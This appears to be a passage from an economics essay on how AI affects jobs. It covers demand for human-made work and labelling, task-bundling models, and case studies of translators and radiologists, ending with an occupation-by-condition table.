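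Attitudes can still protect jobs even if they don't change what people buy. Voters who find AI therapy repugnant may support a ban like the one in Illinois, which applies regardless of what individual clients would choose.

### Proving that a person did it

Buyers can pay a premium for human work only when they believe a person made it, and they are poor at judging whether one did. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures were made by a person. The median participant got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

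People thought their own favorite picture was human-made 77% of the time, while others thought the same pictures were human-made only 55% of the time. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third picked an AI picture as their favorite and believed that a person had made it. Without reliable labels, buyers who dislike AI art may pay extra for it because they think a person made it.

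Cheating can also drive honest artists out. Suppose buyers would pay $20 extra for a print they were sure a person had drawn, and drawing it costs an artist $14 more than using AI. If 80% of the prints sold as hand-drawn really are, a buyer who takes the odds into account will pay $16 extra, and the artist comes out ahead. If only 60% are, the buyer will pay $12 extra, which doesn't cover the artist's added cost but still rewards sellers who lie about using AI. Some artists then stop drawing, which lowers the honest share and the price further.

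Artists can try to prove their effort. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports a small survey of 70 people, mostly students. Participants most often picked videos of the work in progress as a sign of effort, ahead of records of the time spent. Imperfections in the work counted for less. About 73% said they would pay more for human work, but this is only a stated preference. Videos take time to make, and a dishonest seller could generate one with AI.

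Labels can mark either AI work or human work. Pinterest, a site for finding images, lets users filter out AI content in categories such as beauty and home décor. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, has guidelines for labelling, but in an article for Stuff (2025), Abel and Johnson doubt that labels will have much effect. Which kind of work is labelled could affect prices. In a 2023 experiment described by MIT Sloan, people favored human work when they learned who had made the content, but they showed no aversion to AI work. If that still holds, labels on AI work won't help human writers much, and they will need labels on their own work.

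But "human-made" is hard to define. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, a musician can have AI write the lyrics or the backing track without labelling the song, as long as a person keeps final oversight of the whole process. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls it "human washing" when a person paints a picture that AI came up with.

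A strict "human-made" label would exclude almost everybody who uses modern software, and a loose one would tell buyers very little. Readers don't judge work on a sliding scale of AI use, even though that might seem fairer. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, writing by a person and AI together was marked down about as much as writing by AI alone. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports a similar bias against art even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

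In March 2026, the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel over concerns that AI had helped write it. A novelist who used AI only to fix a few chapters therefore has good reason to keep quiet about it. If she has to disclose it anyway, she may as well let AI write more of the book, since readers will mark her down about as much either way. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* argues that people also change how they work with AI when they expect to have to disclose it, because they fear that nobody will recognize their own contribution. Some may then avoid AI altogether, so a label could preserve some human work even before any buyer pays extra for it.

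## How do the conditions combine across occupations?

A translated birth certificate has a fixed form, takes a bilingual reader a few minutes to check and gains nothing from elegant prose or a famous translator. By most of the conditions examined so far, translating one is ideal work for AI. But if the immigration office accepts only a certified translator's version, a person stays involved however well the task meets the other conditions.

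Averaging the conditions would hide the fact that one obstacle can be enough to keep a person in the role. Gao and Huang's forecast allowed for this by giving each task the score of its least automatable activity, but that overstates the obstacle's effect. The certified translator may need only ten minutes to compare AI's version with the original, when translating it herself took an hour. She would still be needed, but for only a sixth of the paid time. Whether she keeps her job depends on what else she does, and on whether it makes sense for one person to combine that work with the checking.

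### When quality multiplies

If a translator translates a contract beautifully but mixes up the buyer and the seller, the translation is useless. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs like this by multiplying the quality of the tasks instead of adding it up. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a single rubber seal called an O-ring failed.

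Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours she spends on it, where a is her productivity. She does best to split her time evenly, which gives

Output = (ah/n)^n

If machines take over k of the tasks and do each at quality θ, she can spend all her hours on the rest:

Output = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

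Suppose a translator has six hours for three tasks: researching the terms, writing the translation and settling doubtful passages with the client. With a = 1, she does each task at quality 2, so her output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

| Tasks the machine does | Output if machine quality is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One | **9** | 18 | 54 |
| Two | 6 | **24** | **216** |
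| All three | 1 | 8 | **216** |

Even a machine half as good as the translator is worth using for one of her three tasks, because she can spend the two hours it saves on the other two tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. A machine of quality 2 matches her original quality on every task. If it does two of them, she can spend all six hours on the third and do it three times as well as before. Output is then 24, but it would fall to 8 if the firm let her go and used the machine for all three.

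The worker's contribution grows from 16 units at machine quality 2 to 32 at quality 4, then falls to zero at quality 6. She can therefore be most valuable to the firm shortly before it stops needing her. Although the machine improves gradually, the best number of tasks to automate jumps from one to two at quality 1.5. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure ratings, which add up the risk task by task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

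The model's weak point is its assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. Few clients have enough doubtful passages to fill six hours. If quality rose only with the square root of time, handing one task to a machine that matched the translator's old standard would raise output by 50% instead of 125%. The model also doesn't determine how many translators the firm hires. At machine quality 2, each translator produces three times as much, counting better quality as more output, so the firm needs fewer translators unless demand also triples.

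Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose it costs $100,000 to automate a task and the worker costs $80,000 a year. If the task is one of 20 equal ones, automating it frees $4,000 worth of the worker's time a year, and the firm needs 25 years to recover its money. If it is the only task left, the firm needs 15 months. A translator who only translates manuals is therefore easier to replace than one who also interviews the engineers and trains the sales staff.

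### When a task can leave the job

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) look instead at the cost of taking a task out of a job. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can help with one task while a person still does both, or it can do that task alone while a person does the other. Suppose an agency pays a translator $40 an hour to spend six hours translating a court filing and two hours going through it with the client's lawyer.

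| Arrangement | Human hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | $320 |
| AI helps her translate | 5 | $200 |
| AI translates alone, and a person needs one hour to get to know the text | 3 | **$120** |
| AI translates alone, and a person needs four hours to get to know the text | 6 | $240 |

In the last two rows, the person who talks to the lawyer didn't write the translation and has to study it first. If studying it takes an hour, the agency splits the job, which makes it a weak bundle. If it takes four hours, the agency keeps the job whole and gives the translator AI to work with, which makes it a strong bundle.

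The tasks left to people when a weak bundle is split may also pay badly. According to Markus’ Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano considers unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation, because many more people can do the narrow job that remains.

Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* lists three factors that strengthen a bundle of tasks, and they overlap with the conditions for substitution. First, the employer may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need, so the work is hard to standardize. Second, doing one task may make the worker better at another, often through tacit knowledge. Third, when several people or machines contribute to one result, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients and regulators want somebody to answer for the whole result.

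Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks. Once customers could book flights online, most agents had little left to sell, and their employment in the US is now more than 60% below its peak. Those who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Accounting includes jobs with weak and strong bundles. US government forecasters expect the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to shrink by 6% through 2034 and the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5%. Frey and Osborne had given accountants and auditors a 94% probability of computerization.

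These examples fit the theory, but they don't test it. Garicano says there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Unless someone measures the cost of splitting a job before AI arrives, researchers can too easily call any job that survives a strong bundle.

The cost of handing work between AI and people can also lead a firm to leave people out. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better if AI already does the steps before and after it. For example, if a translator's polishing adds $3 to the value of a brochure, but sending the file from AI translation to her and then to AI layout costs $5, the firm skips the polishing. The paper finds that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones.

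A strong bundle may not protect everyone in an occupation either. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that the most expert job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears.

### Five kinds of translation

The conditions vary widely within translation. A dishwasher manual repeats the same short sentences, and a bilingual technician can check it against the dishwasher itself. Outside the safety warnings, most mistakes only confuse the reader. Nobody has to certify the manual, and buyers don't ask who translated it.

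A subtitle has to fit into a line or two and be read in a few seconds. When a word is wrong, viewers can often guess the right one from the picture, and they have forgotten the mistake by the next scene. Jokes and insults take more skill to translate, but few viewers would pay extra to have them translated well.

Medical documents have a fixed form too, but a single wrong character can be dangerous. Medical translator Carol Bereuter saw an AI translation that had changed "micro" to "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that she thinks such errors are now harder to spot because the text around them sounds natural. A checker therefore has to compare every figure with the original.

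Court documents raise similar problems. The legal translator Ariella Baltié found that an AI translation from French called the plaintiff "the requester" and turned the standard phrase for "Mrs. X, wife of Y" into a statement that X was marrying Y. Courts and public offices also often require a certified or sworn translator, though the rules differ by country. In Quebec, "certified translator" is a reserved title, as Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) explain in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*. People without the title may still translate, so it protects work only where a client or an authority asks for it.

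Nobody can check a translation of fiction against one correct answer. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) relays an example from the translator Daniel Hahn. "T'es fatigué, toi?" means "Are you tired?", but in the novel it also shows that two characters have moved from formal to informal French. English has only one "you", so the translator has to convey the change some other way or lose it. A clumsy choice harms nobody, and no authority has to approve it. Literary translators do get their names in the book, and some readers follow them from author to author.

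One company offers to translate a novel with AI for $100. A popular book is more likely than an obscure one to earn enough to pay a human translator, just as it is more likely to support its author. Publishers are therefore likely to use AI first for books they would never have paid anyone to translate.

### What has happened to translators

Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month. Matching that would take 20 million human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day for 20 days a month, so most of it can't be work that anyone would have paid for.

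Figures from China are more useful. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing and cited the industry's 2026 report. Machines alone complete almost 30% of translation tasks, and people correct a machine's draft (post-editing) in about 40%. The value of the industry's output fell in 2025, but its workforce grew by 0.9% to 6.87 million.

If post-editing takes half as long as translating, and the remaining 30% still takes people the full time, a given amount of text needs only half as much human labor. The volume of text would then have to double to keep everyone equally busy. The industry might instead have kept its headcount while many people worked fewer hours or earned less. Part of the fall in output is also due to the industry's figures leaving out technology companies that sell AI translation.

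Post-editing can still be slow. Colliander describes a study of 119 Wikipedia articles translated with AI, in which people changed 27% of the text before publication. Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors that AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. John Zimmerman, whose organization did the work, thinks unedited AI translation is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists but not for an encyclopedia.

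Separate figures for each kind of text are scarce and mostly come from individuals. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, is based on interviews with four translators. AI Directory summarizes a *Financial Times* report that quotes other translators.

| Kind of text | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| General and technical text, including manuals | Usual rates of 150–200 yuan per 1,000 characters, compared with 350–500 for high-end work in 2017 | Chinese interviews |
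| Subtitles | AI captions at live events helped cut interpreting orders by at least 20% | Chinese interviews |
| Medical | One owner charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017 | One Chinese company |
| Legal and academic | Rates per word fell by about 50% | One translator |
| Fiction | AI costs $100 a book, but Peng says no reputable publisher prints unedited machine translation | An advertised price and an opinion |

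The comparison for general text exaggerates the fall in rates, because the older rate was for high-end work. The caption figure covers interpreters, not people who subtitle films. The medical company's success is also relative, since the 600,000 to 700,000 yuan it earns a year is still somewhat less than it earned before the pandemic.

The legal rate is the most surprising entry. Mistakes in legal texts are expensive, so a translator still has to look for them, but clients now pay her for checking rather than translating, and her price has fallen. Medical work held up better at the one company with figures, perhaps because its owner sells interpreting at confidential meetings, where clients need her in person.

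National employment figures for translators conflict, and they don't separate work on manuals from work on novels. Translators' share of US employment has fallen by almost 20% from its peak in the last five years, and their typical wage has dropped below the economy-wide average, according to AI Directory. But IBISWorld, a market research firm, counts 101,893 people in the US translation and interpreting industry in 2026, after average growth of 3.1% a year since 2021. That total includes managers and sales staff, while many translators work for schools, hospitals or themselves. Slator, an industry news site, reports that nearly a third of the 78,300 US translators and interpreters in 2023 were self-employed. Translation companies could therefore grow while many translators lost work.

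The best evidence that machines caused part of the decline is from before language models. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared US areas after Google Translate became available as a phone app, and found that translator employment fell where people used it more. A nationwide slump would not produce that pattern, although areas with many Google Translate users may differ in other ways.

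Translators who still have work often describe worse conditions. Colliander reports that in a Swedish union survey, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments and 46% said it was pushing down pay. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed 197 Quebec translators in late 2025 and found that 29% were thinking of leaving because of AI. In a poll of British linguists by CIOL, their professional body, 42% were pessimistic about the year ahead, but more than half were optimistic or neutral. None of these surveys covers people who have already left.

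Interpreters at the US company LanguageLine have kept their jobs but complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout, according to *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026). These changes would not show up in a count of jobs.

Beginners seem to have the worst prospects. The Chinese translators say that clients now want people with years of experience, while the low-priced jobs where beginners used to gain it have gone to AI or pay too little. Of the 48 Quebec translators who could supervise students, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing.

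### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within a decade. A year later, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Imas reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has since approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology.

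But the number of US radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, and their average salary has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, a 2026 essay. Vacancy rates are near a record high. Employers wouldn't have raised pay by 63% if AI had left them with more radiologists than they needed.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quotes on his blog, says he knows of no one who has identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. He suspects that describing a job as a bundle of tasks leaves something out. People find it easy to divide other people's jobs into tasks, he argues, but few would accept that description of their own.

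The outcome can be very different. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, studied iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 medical checkup centers. Each center used to have two or three radiologists reading its scans. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025. AI now marks suspicious areas first, then a radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centers, reads the whole scan and makes the decision.

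iKang cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year, so each one went from 20,000 images to 50,000. The company estimates that AI halved reading time, which by itself would have reduced the staff to 200. Pooling the work presumably saved the other 40, because a small center no longer needed two radiologists for a few scans. iKang mostly kept experienced people and raised their pay. That fits the tendency for pay to rise when technology takes over the less expert tasks. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that employment can fall at the same time, because fewer people qualify for the rest of the job.

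The company says its error rates fell and that complaints dropped by about half, though from a small base. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked these figures. One of the researchers, Jin Li, also helped develop the theory of weak and strong bundles, so it is notable that he reports a case where so many radiologists lost their jobs.

The theory may explain the difference, because the two jobs involve different tasks despite sharing a name. A hospital radiologist also advises surgeons, talks to patients and decides how to pursue an unclear finding, and knowing the patient can help her read the scan. At iKang, reading scans was already separate from the rest of the medical work before AI arrived. Radiologists sat at separate workstations and read one scan after another, while a general physician combined their findings with the patient's other results.

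Legal rules explain less of the growth in the US, because law and liability can stop the number of radiologists from falling to zero but can't make it grow. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) argues that radiology is a poor guide to other occupations because patients can't legally choose AI instead of a radiologist. Hospitals also have to consider who would pay if AI missed a tumor. But iKang has 60% fewer radiologists, even though a person still reads every scan and some centers keep a radiologist on site to satisfy local rules.

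Payment rules probably also contribute to the difference between US hospitals and iKang. US insurers generally pay a fee for a doctor's interpretation of each scan, so a hospital that let AI read scans alone could lose that income. iKang sells annual checkups, mostly to employers, and keeps whatever it saves on reading the scans. However, no one has measured how many radiologists the fees keep employed.

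Rising scan volumes are the most likely reason the number of radiologists has grown. Suppose reading takes half of a hospital radiologist's time and AI halves it. Each case then takes 25% less of her time, and the hospital needs 17% more radiologists only if it has 56% more cases. At iKang, where reading was nearly the whole job, the number of images would have had to grow to 2.5 times its old level to keep 400 people employed. But cheaper scan reading doesn't increase the number of employees who need an annual checkup.

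iKang differs from US hospitals in several ways at once, so one company isn't enough to tell how much each difference matters. A US chain that only does screening would be a better comparison, because it would do the same narrow job as iKang under American law and fees.

### The occupations side by side

In the table below, "AI" means a condition favors giving the work to AI, "person" means it favors keeping a person, and "mixed" means it depends on the case. Bold ratings rest on data or a legal rule, and the others are judgments. Only 11 of the 77 ratings are bold, and none of those are for translation, because the translation figures rarely distinguish between kinds of text.

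Some of the bold ratings also rest on weak evidence. The ratings for checkup scans depend on iKang's own account, and the rating for human authorship in therapy comes from a survey of attitudes rather than from what clients pay.

The table's rows alone don't predict employment. The rows for court documents and hospital radiology differ in only one column, but one legal translator's rates halved while radiologists' pay rose by 63%. The table leaves out how fast demand is growing and how well the remaining tasks fit together, and radiologists are better off on both.

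| Work | Standardized output | Checking cost | Good-enough output | Error cost | Tacit knowledge | Human sign-off | Human authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | AI | AI | AI | Mixed | AI | AI | AI |
| Subtitles | AI | AI | AI | AI | Mixed | AI | AI |
| Medical documents | AI | Person | Person | Person | Mixed | Mixed | AI |
| Court documents | Mixed | Mixed | Person | Person | Mixed | Person | AI |
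| Literary fiction | Person | Person | Mixed | AI | Person | AI | Mixed |
| Hospital radiology | Mixed | Person | Person | Person | Mixed | **Person** | AI |
| Checkup scans (iKang) | AI | **Mixed** | Person | Person | **AI** | **Mixed** | AI |
| Software | Mixed | **Mixed** | **Mixed** | Mixed | Mixed | AI | AI |
| Customer service | AI | Mixed | **Mixed** | AI | **AI** | AI | Mixed |
| Audit | AI | Mixed | Person | Person | Mixed | **Person** | AI |
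| Therapy | Person | Person | Mixed | Person | Person | **Mixed** | **Person** |
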